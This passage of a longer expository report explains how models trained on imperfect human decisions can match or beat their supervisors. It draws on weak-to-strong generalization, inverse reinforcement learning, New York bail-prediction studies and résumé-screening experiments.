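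They reported the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

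On 22 language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when the two models were closer in size. Recovery was lowest for predicting which chatbot answer human raters would prefer, at about 10% and almost never above 20%. Burns and colleagues also tried adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer, even when it contradicted the label. On the language tasks, this raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it helped little or did harm in some other settings.

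The student's success needs explaining because it was trained to match wrong labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data it should copy the supervisor, errors included. They saw this begin to happen when the student was much larger than the supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had finished its first pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

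### Which errors the student copies

Burns and colleagues ran several tests in which the labels were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. In one, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, and it did hardly any better than the supervisor. When they replaced these errors with random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, they put the errors on the longest questions. The student learned these errors much faster than those of a real small model, because errors that depend on question length are an easy pattern to learn.

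They also made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to the end of each question. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Even with the confidence term, it was under 5%.

These results are bad news for institutions that hope a capable model won't reproduce their habits. A habit of penalising foreign surnames, or of refusing every claim after day 28, is as easy to learn as "wrong when long". Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, but those supervisors were small models. They warn that a future model may represent human behaviour, including human mistakes, much more accurately, which would make that behaviour easier to imitate.

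Later work has tried to explain when the student outperforms its teacher. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can correct a teacher that has fitted its own data too closely, if the student's training penalizes complicated solutions more heavily. They also show that a student can take the easy features of a task from its teacher and supply the harder ones from its earlier training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists another existing explanation, that training stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines what each model knows that the other doesn't, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. On this view, a supervisor that is right 70% of the time can help a student that starts at 60%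 reach 75%, because they know different things.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) found that the student's gain roughly equals the amount by which it still disagrees with its supervisor after training. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a more exact account for a simple type of student, one that finds the closest match to its labels among the patterns it can represent. Split the supervisor's error into a part P that the student can represent and a part Q that it cannot. Then, in average squared error,

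supervisor's error = P + Q

student's error = P + A

where A is the error the student would have made even with correct labels. The student inherits P in full, filters out Q, and beats its supervisor only if Q is larger than A. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one situation and 6 in another, depending only on which part the large errors fall into. An officer's extra strictness on Fridays, for example, belongs to Q when the record has no dates.

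Comparing several supervisors does not solve the problem, because if all of them are too strict by the same amount, the differences between them are the same as if none were. Li and Cai construct two situations in which each supervisor gives the same labels, but a student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. No method can tell the situations apart without some correct labels, however much unlabelled data it has. Choosing between supervisors may take only a few correct labels, since the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how they differ, not on how complex the student is.

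### Inferring the aim behind flawed behaviour

Another approach is to work out what people were trying to do and train a program to do it. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a score, called a reward, that would explain people's behaviour. Reinforcement learning then trains a program to maximize that reward, and the program can pursue the same aim more skilfully than the people it learned from.

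Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard assumption about how people choose. A person in situation s takes action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

Here Q(s,a) is the long-run value of the action to that person (unrelated to Li and Cai's Q), σ measures how erratic the choices are, and the sum runs over all available actions. The method searches for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. A driver who misses a turn one day in twenty still shows a preference for taking it. Rawat and Rust's largest example is Google Maps, which used 110 million trips to learn what travellers want from a route and improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

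The formula treats occasional slips as noise but a consistent error as a preference. If the driver takes a slow road every day because she has never heard of the bypass, someone using the method would conclude that she likes the slow road.

Even when people make no consistent errors, many rewards explain the same behaviour. In an extreme example, Rawat and Rust set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it, which fits the record perfectly but reveals nothing about why they act. Knowing the reward of one action in every situation can narrow the possibilities, as can watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments, if the formula describes them correctly. People often depart from it. Many discount the future hyperbolically, meaning that a short delay matters a great deal to them but a further delay matters much less. *Partial Identifiability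 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for such people the method generally can't recover enough about the reward to identify the best course of action.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general limit. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

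Three explanations fit the officer who refuses every claim after day 28. She may want to apply the rule but wrongly believe that the deadline is absolute. She may want to save the city money and do so effectively. Or she may want late claimants to get their grants but always do the opposite of what she wants. All three predict the same refusals in every office she might move to.

Preferring the simplest explanation cannot reliably separate an aim from its opposite, although it rules out absurd explanations in most sciences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, some useless explanations are very simple, such as one in which a person wants nothing and merely follows a fixed list of actions. They also show that every explanation has a mirror image, with the aim and the planning both reversed,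 that is about equally simple.

They argue but do not prove that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the useless ones, because it has to state the exact size of every bias. A critic can answer that real aims and biases produced the behaviour, so a full description of them might be the shortest program. Even then, its mirror image would be nearly as short.

Prediction is still possible. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a wrong account of someone's aims can work well for imitating them. It fails for finding out what they really want, which a program must know to correct their mistakes.

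### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs normative assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as reasonable planning. They connect this to David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share such assumptions.

Some researchers assume a particular bias, such as hyperbolic discounting or planning only a few steps ahead, and estimate its strength together with the person's preferences. This works if they have picked the right bias. Others start from situations where the person's aim is clear. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game, and uses the choice of serve to infer how likely the server thinks each option is to succeed.

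Institutions have an advantage here because their rules state at least part of the aim. The city's rule allows late claims with a good reason, so the officer's job cannot be only to save money. But the rule doesn't specify whether a broken phone is a good reason, so normative labels are needed to determine whether an office that accepts one is making a mistake or reading the rule sensibly.

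## New York bail: predicting judges or predicting defendants

New York's bail law stated nearly the whole aim of the bail decision. Soon after an arrest, before guilt or punishment is decided, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait at home or in jail until the case ends. Most large American counties tell judges to consider both whether the defendant would come back to court and whether he would commit another crime. New York law let judges consider only whether he would come back.

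For bail, the normative target rests on a prediction of whether the defendant will return to court, so attendance records, an outcome target, can show how well judges apply the rule. Sentencing would be much harder to check, because the right sentence also depends on things like remorse and deterrence, which nobody measures. The bail law did not settle how much risk justifies jail. One judge may jail everyone with more than a 20% chance of missing court, and another only those above 50%, and both may be applying the law. But neither should jail the safer of two defendants and release the riskier one. Studies of New York's judges therefore look for mistakes in how judges rank defendants by risk.

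### Predicting defendants

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every arrest in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. About 758,000 of these needed a bail decision. The researchers set some aside for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants, and 15.2% of those released later missed a court date. The paper calls missing court "crime" because it can lead to a new charge, so its headline reductions in New York "crime" are reductions in missed court dates.

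The researchers trained a model to predict whether a released defendant would miss court, using mainly his current charge, criminal record and age. They did not give it his race. The model consists of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the defendant has missed court before. They added the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree mainly to the cases that the earlier ones predicted badly.

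In cases it had not seen before, the model predicted that the riskiest 1% of defendants had a 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges released almost half of these defendants, and 56.3% of those released missed court. These releases weren't necessarily mistakes, because the judges may have known the risk and still thought jail was worse.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Within one courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so the judges see similar defendants. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had jailed its extra defendants in order of risk, all of them could have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did.

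The comparison also avoids the problem of selective labels, because the researchers never have to guess what a jailed person would have done. They start with the people whom the most lenient judges released, whose later behaviour they know, and use the model to choose which of them to jail. On average across the four stricter groups of judges, the model could have matched the judges' reduction in missed court dates with 48% as many extra people in jail. With the same number of extra people in jail, it could have made the reduction 76% larger.

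This would be misleading if the most lenient judges were especially good at spotting dangers that the records leave out, because the model builds on their choices. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on people whom those judges had released. If the judges had this skill, the people they released would behave better than similar-looking people released by stricter judges, and the model would predict too few missed court dates for the stricter judges' group. Its predictions for that group were about right.

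In a more ambitious simulation, the model ranked all the defendants, which meant releasing some people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers assumed that these people would have behaved like similar people who went free. With the same number in jail, missed court dates fell by 24.7%. Alternatively, the number in jail could fall by about 42% with no increase in missed court dates. The assumption favours the model if judges had good reasons, not recorded in the data, for jailing some people who appear low-risk. So the researchers also tried the harshest assumption, that whenever the model released a larger share of people at a given level of risk than the most lenient judges did, every additional person missed court. The two reductions shrank to 14.4% and 18.5%.

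### Predicting judges

Psychologists already knew that a model of an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied clinicians who used a personality test to judge whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple weighted formula to each clinician's judgments, and on average the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians. Robyn Dawes found something similar for a graduate admissions committee in 1971. The method became known as judgmental bootstrapping.

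A little algebra explains how this can happen. Split the expert's ratings into the part that the formula reproduces and a remainder. Measure accuracy by the correlation with the true outcome, and let r be the correlation between the formula's ratings and the expert's. If the remainder has nothing to do with the outcome, then

expert's accuracy = r × formula's accuracy

If the formula's accuracy is 0.5 and r is 0.8, the expert's accuracy is only 0.4. The expert can beat the formula only if the remainder contains enough useful information to make up the difference.

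Kleinberg and colleagues think the early studies comparing experts with formulas are hard to assess, since many ignored selective labels and some measured only one of the expert's several aims. They used bail to repeat the comparison under better conditions. They trained a new model on the same information about each defendant, but gave it the descriptive target of whether the judge released him. This judge model was not trained on data about who came back to court.

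They then tested the judge model in the same way as the defendant model. They took the people whom the most lenient judges had released and simulated jailing more of them, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to jail. The table shows how much missed court dates fall, relative to the most lenient group, for each way of choosing the extra people to jail.

| Group of judges | Extra people jailed | Judges choose | Judge model chooses | Defendant model chooses |
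|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third | 9.6 points | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 13.5 points | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

The judge model beats the judges in every row, and by this measure its advantage over them is between a third and a half of the defendant model's. The share is about half if the models are compared by how many fewer extra people they would jail to match the judges' results. For example, the second group of judges had a jailing rate 6.6 percentage points higher than the most lenient judges. The same effect required an increase of 4.7 points with the judge model and 2.8 with the defendant model.

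The copy did better than the judge, even though judges see things it does not, such as how the defendant behaves and what he is wearing. Whatever led judges away from their usual pattern must therefore have done more harm than good on average, although economists commonly assume that private information of this kind improves decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges treat noise as if it were signal. Some of what judges notice in court may still be useful, but the useless part must outweigh it.

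A model that imitates many judges might also outperform them by pooling their opinions, as the chess models did by majority vote. To check this, the researchers trained a separate model on each of seven judges with very large caseloads. Each model also outperformed the stricter groups of judges, which suggests that much of the noise is within each judge's own decisions. However, the researchers compared each model with those groups, not directly with the judge it imitated.

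They used the judge model to rank people and set the number jailed separately. This matters because the number of people in jail would change if a court took the likelier decision in every case. In the invented benefits office, taking the likelier decision turned a 30% chance of a grant into a refusal for everyone.

### What the copy keeps

The judge model performs much worse than the defendant model, presumably because it repeats the judges' shared errors. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges give too little weight to a defendant's past record. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, the study's later version also found that judges tend to release high-risk people whose current charge is minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge is serious. A model trained on their decisions will learn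 to weigh charges and records the same way.

The judge model may also learn a racial gap. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, compared release rates for white and Black defendants in New York City and, after allowing for differences in the risk of misconduct, attributed two-thirds of the gap to the release decisions themselves. The model had no information about race, but other details of a case can partly reveal it, as surnames and birthplaces did at St George's.

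Some of judges' errors are missing from a model of their decisions only because the training data omit what caused them. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a model to predict judges' bail decisions from defendants' mug shots alone. The mug shot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in jailing. Judges were more likely to release people who looked well-groomed or had heavier faces. Jailing rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively attribute the influence of faces to judicial error.

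The New York records contained no photographs, so the judge model could not learn to predict jail from a defendant's untidy appearance. Adding photographs would probably make the model better at predicting judges' decisions, but might make it worse at deciding cases.

### Testing one judge at a time

Kleinberg and colleagues mostly pooled their judges' decisions. Rambachan (2022) points out in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that pooling assumes the judges all have the same priorities and the same kind of private information. Rambachan developed a test of whether any priorities and private information could make a single judge's decisions reasonable.

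Researchers have to assume something about a judge's priorities, because a judge who may care about every detail of a case for its own sake can justify any pattern of decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty in inferring people's aims from their behaviour. Rambachan addresses it by listing the features a judge may care about directly, such as the defendant's age, and assuming that everything else matters only as evidence of risk.

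The test then takes defendants who are alike in the listed features and sorts them into ten groups by predicted risk. For each group g, let F be the share of released defendants who missed court, and let D be the largest share of jailed defendants who could have missed court if the judge had released them. A judge who predicts accurately must satisfy

max F(g) ≤ min D(g)

This is because such a judge releases only people whose risk, given what she knows, is below some threshold. The average risk of the people she releases is therefore below that threshold, and the average risk of the people she jails is above it. If F in one group is higher than D in another, no single threshold is consistent with her decisions, and she has released people who were riskier than some of those she jailed.

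D is calculated using the outcomes of people released by more lenient judges. Suppose that in one risk group the most lenient judges release 90% of defendants, and 9% of the group are released and miss court. Even if the 10% in jail would all have missed court, at most 19% of the group would miss court if everyone were released. A stricter judge sees similar people and releases 70%, and 5% of her group are released and miss court. So at most 14% of her group (19% minus 5%) were jailed and would have missed court. She jailed 30%, so D is 14/30, or about 47%. If 55% of the people she released from a riskier group missed court, she fails the test, because 55% is higher than D.

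*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. After a correction for running many tests at once, 20% of the judges failed when the test allowed them to care directly about race and age, and 32% failed when it allowed them to care directly about race and whether the charge was a felony. These are minimum figures, because a judge fails only if nothing the judge might have known could explain the decisions.

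The judges who failed did not distinguish enough between very safe and very risky defendants. Their worst errors all involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest of the ten risk groups, and every judge passed when the researchers tested only the middle six.

This affects how a court should use an algorithm. Rambachan measured results with a weighted score that counts both missed court dates and jailings. For judges who had failed the test, letting an algorithm decide only the extreme cases did at least as well as the judges and improved the worst-case score by up to 20%. Letting it decide every case could make that score up to 25% worse, depending on the weights. Judges may know something useful about the cases in the middle.

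The records also predate 2019, when New York substantially changed its bail law, and judges may not make the same mistakes under the new rules.

### Whether the judges were trying to do something else

A judge who ranks defendants differently from the model may have other aims, such as preventing violence more than missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by measuring other outcomes in their simulation. When the model ranked defendants only by their risk of missing court, with the same number in jail, rearrests fell by 11%, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery fell by 13%.

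Racial equality is another possible aim. In the simulation, the Black and Hispanic share of people in jail rose from 88.9% to 90.1%. When the researchers held each group's share at the judges' level, missed court dates fell by 24.6% instead of 24.7%, so the gain did not depend on raising the minority share of people in jail.

Among defendants released without having to pay anything, the riskiest 1% missed court 59% of the time. Judges may also have meant to jail other risky defendants and set their bail too low, but that would not explain these releases.

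The data did not include defendants' jobs or families, so a judge who spared parents jail for their children's sake could look like a poor forecaster even if she predicted risk well. She would still be departing from New York's rule, which treated a defendant's family only as evidence of whether he would return to court. A model trained on her decisions would learn that departure whether it came from kindness or error.

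Another objection is that arrest records are an imperfect measure of crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes go unreported, and that the number recorded depends partly on police resources. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, a model trained on rearrests may rate its residents as more dangerous even when they behave like everyone else. Courts record missed dates much more reliably, so the main New York results are fairly safe from this problem. It is more serious for Rambachan and Ludwig's finding that at least 64% of the judges fail when the outcome includes rearrest. It is also more serious for a national version of the Kleinberg study, with 151,461 felony defendants, in which the model reduced missed court dates and rearrests together by 18.8%. The judge model beat the judges in the national data too.

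### Judges who overrule the algorithm

All these gains would require judges to do whatever the model recommends. In real courts they often don't, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithms have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The first randomized trial in a working court covered 1,891 cases. Some judges received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, and followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the score.

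The tool may be partly to blame. A comparison using data from this trial found that the score's recommendations were worse than the judges' unaided decisions and called for cash bail too often. Most tools in use are simple weighted scores of this kind. New York's judges already had a six-question checklist during the period covered by Kleinberg and colleagues' data, so the model was compared with judges who had some statistical help.

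An older experiment had a larger effect on what judges did. In Philadelphia in 1981, researchers gave 8 of 16 judges, chosen at random, bail guidelines based on predicted risk. Their decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the advice. But judges might also follow guidelines simply because they look official.

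Judges' departures from risk scores can reflect other aims as well as mistakes. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges who received risk scores before sentencing. The judges gave young defendants lighter sentences than their high scores implied. A post on the legal blog Summary, Judgment describes this as persuasive evidence that the judges had goals other than predicting reoffending, which they are entitled to have at sentencing. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the same judges also departed from the recommendations by giving Black defendants longer sentences. A model trained on the Virginia sentences would learn both patterns, and the labels would not distinguish mercy from possible bias.

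Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues in which some of the 62 bail judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. To find what set these judges apart, the researchers added details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and the defendant's address, to a model that predicted the judges' decisions. These details improved the model's predictions for the successful judges and worsened them for the others. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

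Information outside the usual records can therefore improve one judge's decisions and worsen another's. A court could train a model on only the successful judges' decisions, but it would need records of what defendants did after release to identify those judges.

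## Résumé screening: learning from inconsistent recruiters

The studies of New York's judges depended on differences between lenient and strict judges, and employers' records contain similar inconsistencies. A recruiter who usually rejects graduates of little-known colleges will occasionally interview one, perhaps because she is in a good mood, and the firm then learns about a kind of applicant it normally never meets. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) works out when such exceptions are frequent enough for an algorithm trained on the firm's records to overcome the recruiter's bias.

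### Lapses as accidental experiments

In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Type 1 candidates pass the interview with probability p₁, and Type 0 candidates pass with the lower probability p₀. The recruiter earns a bonus r if the candidate passes, but also gets a private satisfaction b from choosing Type 0, which is the bias. A random shock η (eta) also affects each choice. It stands for things like the weather or a football result, and has nothing to do with the candidates' ability. The recruiter chooses the Type 1 candidate when

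r·p₁ + η > r·p₀ + b

Let q be the share of cases in which a recruiter makes the better choice. Cowgill considers recruiters for whom q is at most one half.

The engineer who builds the algorithm sees each candidate's type and whether the firm made an offer, but not whom the recruiter interviewed. A candidate who never got an interview looks the same as one who failed it. In these records, the offer rate is q·p₁ for Type 1 and (1 − q)·p₀ for Type 0. The algorithm always picks the type with the higher rate, so it picks Type 1 only if

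q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

Suppose Type 1 candidates pass 60% of the time and Type 0 candidates 20%. The threshold is then 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

| Recruiter picks Type 1 | Offer rate, Type 1 | Offer rate, Type 0 | Algorithm picks | Recruiter's picks who pass | Algorithm's picks who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 20% | Type 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 16% | Type 0 | 28% | 20% |
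| 30% of the time | 18% | 14% | Type 1 | 32% | 60% |

If the recruiter never lapses, the algorithm copies the recruiter exactly. If the recruiter lapses occasionally, the algorithm does worse than the recruiter, because the recruiter selects the better candidates only during lapses and the algorithm never lapses. When the lapse rate is above the threshold, the algorithm reverses the recruiter's preference.

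A model trained only on the recruiter's choices would pick Type 0 in every row, since the recruiter usually does. Including the interview result in the label lowers the share of lapses needed for the model to pick Type 1 from 50% to 25%. If the engineer also knew whom the recruiter had interviewed, even rare lapses would be enough in a large dataset, because 60% of interviewed Type 1 candidates would have passed, compared with 20% of interviewed Type 0 candidates. The 25% threshold exists because the records count rejected applicants as failures. In Rambachan and Roth's analysis, counting them this way also passed on bias.

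The condition is easiest to meet when the overlooked candidates are much better than the favoured ones. If the pass rates were 60% and 50%, the recruiter would have to pick Type 1 more than 45% of the time. Cowgill also writes that a large bias takes less noise to correct than a small one, but his formulas support this only if "large" means costly to the firm. A recruiter with a stronger distaste for equally good candidates picks them less often, so reaching the threshold takes more noise.

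Agreement with past decisions is as poor a guide here as it was at St George's. The algorithm agrees with the recruiter every time in the first row of the table, but only 30% of the time in the third. Cowgill similarly warns that experts' decisions may be better on average and still make worse training data, because research he cites suggests that experts are more consistent than other people but more biased towards their own field.

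The argument holds only if the lapses are unrelated to the candidates' ability. Differences between recruiters can also serve as lapses if the firm assigns applications to recruiters at random. But if a recruiter interviews a Type 1 candidate only when something outside the data impresses her, the algorithm may overrate Type 1 candidates, much as in Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal.

Cowgill suggests that a firm could use a "noise audit" to estimate the noise in its decisions before building anything. A simple version would give the same applications to several recruiters and compare their answers. In *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025) question whether such audits are feasible, because in their simulation the noise in a whole group could not easily be traced to individuals. An audit would also not give the firm p₁ and p₀,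 which it needs to calculate the threshold.

### A test with software engineers

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand résumés from the previous four years to predict who would pass its interviews and receive an offer. Like the engineer in the model, the developers ignored the difference between failing an interview and never having one.

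The algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants over roughly a year and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of the 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, while recruiters screened the others as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

Recruiters chose to interview about half of the approved applicants even without the algorithm's help. The automatic interviews raised that share by 30 percentage points, so the additional people were ones the algorithm liked and the recruiters would have turned down. Nobody can say which individuals these were, but their success rate follows from comparing the two halves:

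success rate = difference in offer rates / difference in interview rates

For example, if automatic interviews add 30 interviews and 11 offers per 100 applicants, the rate is 11/30, or about 37%, the figure Cowgill reports. These marginal candidates were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters had picked. They were also 18% more likely to accept the offer, according to the paper's abstract (the main text gives about 15%). Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by lines of code added or deleted per day. Lines of code are a crude measure, but the company did not reward programmers for writing more of them and had colleagues review every change, so programmers had little reason to pad their work.

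Cowgill attributes the gain to applicants whom recruiters had judged in a biased but inconsistent way. These applicants tended to come from non-elite colleges, to lack a referral or previous experience, and to have unusual credentials and strong soft skills. Interviewers rated the algorithm's picks higher than the recruiters' on leadership and cultural fit, though not on general aptitude. These findings fit the model, but the evidence about who drove the gain is weaker than the evidence for the gain, because the 2020 draft states the finding about these applicants in its abstract and introduction but has only headings where the results by group and the test of noise should be.

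An algorithm that penalizes a group can still help that group if it replaces recruiters who penalized it more. If recruiters subtract ten points for inexperience and the algorithm subtracts four, inexperienced applicants gain from the switch. Cowgill therefore warns against judging an algorithm by its internal weights alone. At St George's, the weights revealed the discrimination but not whether the panel's own marking was harsher than the algorithm's.

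The experiment offered automatic interviews only to applicants the algorithm recommended, so the company did not learn about strong applicants whom both the algorithm and the recruiters overlooked. Such applicants may also become harder to find. When recruiters knew the algorithm's recommendation, they agreed with it in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when they judged independently (excluding applicants who had withdrawn). Recruiters who defer to the algorithm make fewer inconsistent decisions, so the next set of training data will contain fewer accidental experiments.

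### Interviewing people to learn about them

A firm can also run such experiments on purpose. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

The researchers built two models and trained both on the applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017, with a label recording whether the company hired them. Each model then chose whom to interview among the applicants of the next 16 months, and the researchers updated its training data after every 100 applications. The first was an ordinary supervised model, which picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of a hire. The second adds a bonus for uncertainty:

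score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is greater for applicants whose features are rare in the training data. Suppose two applicants both have a predicted chance of 10%, with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point for one and 5 for the other. Their scores are about 12% and 20%, so the less familiar applicant gets the interview. The result then enters the training data, and the bonus for similar applicants shrinks.

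| | All applicants | Recruiters' picks | Supervised model's picks | Exploring model's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that lead to a hire | – | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic | 13% | 9% | 4% | 24% |
| White | 29% | 34% | 40% | 33% |
| Asian | 58% | 57% | 56% | 43% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |

By these estimates, either model would roughly triple the recruiters' success rate. The supervised model would interview less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did, and the exploring model would interview more than twice as many.

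Li and colleagues tested the models on past applications, not in a live trial. The company had never interviewed most of the people the models picked, so they estimated those people's chances from similar applicants whom recruiters had interviewed. As with New York's judges, the estimates would be too high if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data leave out. But the company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and the strictest recruiters' picks did no better than those of lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had not noticed such weaknesses.

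The exploring model's figures are also limited because it could learn only from those of its picks whom recruiters had interviewed, so its uncertainty about unfamiliar applicants shrank slowly. In real use it would learn faster and might stop favouring them sooner.

Li and colleagues also trained a model on a descriptive target, the recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. Among interviewed applicants, those the model scored higher were no more likely to be hired, and perhaps slightly less likely. When this imitation model and the supervised model disagreed about who belonged in the top half, the company had hired 7% of the imitation model's choices and 17% of the supervised model's. In New York, a model that imitated judges outperformed them because their usual pattern of decisions tracked risk. But the recruiters' usual pattern was almost unrelated to who got hired, so following it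 more consistently would have achieved little.

The exploring model used applicants' race, ethnicity and gender, which may be illegal for an employer to do. Without this information, 14% of the applicants it picked were Black or Hispanic, and its estimated success rate fell only slightly. A supervised model with a racial quota did much worse, with about 10% of its picks leading to a hire. Li and colleagues think this is because the quota applied to every batch of 100 applications, including batches with few strong minority candidates.

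Exploration led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews, and 16 months was too short to show a clear benefit. The benefit was easier to see in a simulation in which the researchers steadily raised the quality of Black applicants. The supervised model rarely picked them and was slow to adjust, while the exploring model soon picked them almost exclusively. In simulations where the quality of a minority group fell, the exploring model picked far fewer of its members, which a fixed quota would not allow.

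### What the label still takes from the firm

An applicant's interview result is an outcome of the recruiter's decision, but it is also the interviewers' decision. As a label, it is therefore an outcome target for a model that replaces recruiters and a descriptive target for one that replaces interviewers. At the company in Cowgill's experiment, interviewers mostly made up their own questions. If they favour people like themselves, the algorithm will learn to find applicants they like. A label that records hires also depends on whether the applicant accepts, but the firm still decides whether to make an offer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their results as improvements by the firm's own standard.

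Cowgill extended his model to unfair interviewers. Suppose they wrongly fail a share δ (delta) of the Type 1 candidates who should pass. The algorithm now picks Type 1 only if

q·p₁·(1 − δ) > (1 − q)·p₀

In the last row of the earlier table, where the recruiter picks Type 1 30% of the time, the algorithm would go back to Type 0 once δ rose above about 22%. A noisier recruiter would raise this threshold, but q is never more than one half, so no amount of inconsistency among recruiters can make the algorithm favour Type 1 once p₁(1 − δ) falls below p₀. With pass rates of 60% and 20%, that happens when δ exceeds two-thirds, and with rates of 60% and 50%, when it exceeds one-sixth.

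Deliberate exploration has the same weakness. An exploring model would send interviewers more applicants from the disadvantaged group, and the interviewers would unfairly fail them. The model's uncertainty about the group would shrink around an estimate that is too low. In Li and colleagues' data, the Black and Hispanic share of the exploring model's picks did not decline over time, so enough of those applicants must have succeeded to keep their scores up, though the interviewers may still have treated them unfairly.

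Job performance provides a partial check. Li and colleagues had ratings for only 180 employees, and those who most resembled the recruiters' usual choices were less likely to get the top rating. But the ratings are also judgments by the firm's managers, and because all 180 employees had passed every stage of selection, their ratings are weak evidence about the applicants who did not.

Applicants' later careers elsewhere provide a more independent check. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same interviews with applicants for technology jobs in the United States, then looked up the applicants' careers 12 months later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work and how senior their jobs were. Shortlists based on the AI's scores also contained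 over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more applicants from underrepresented racial minorities. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer influenced their scores for the rest.

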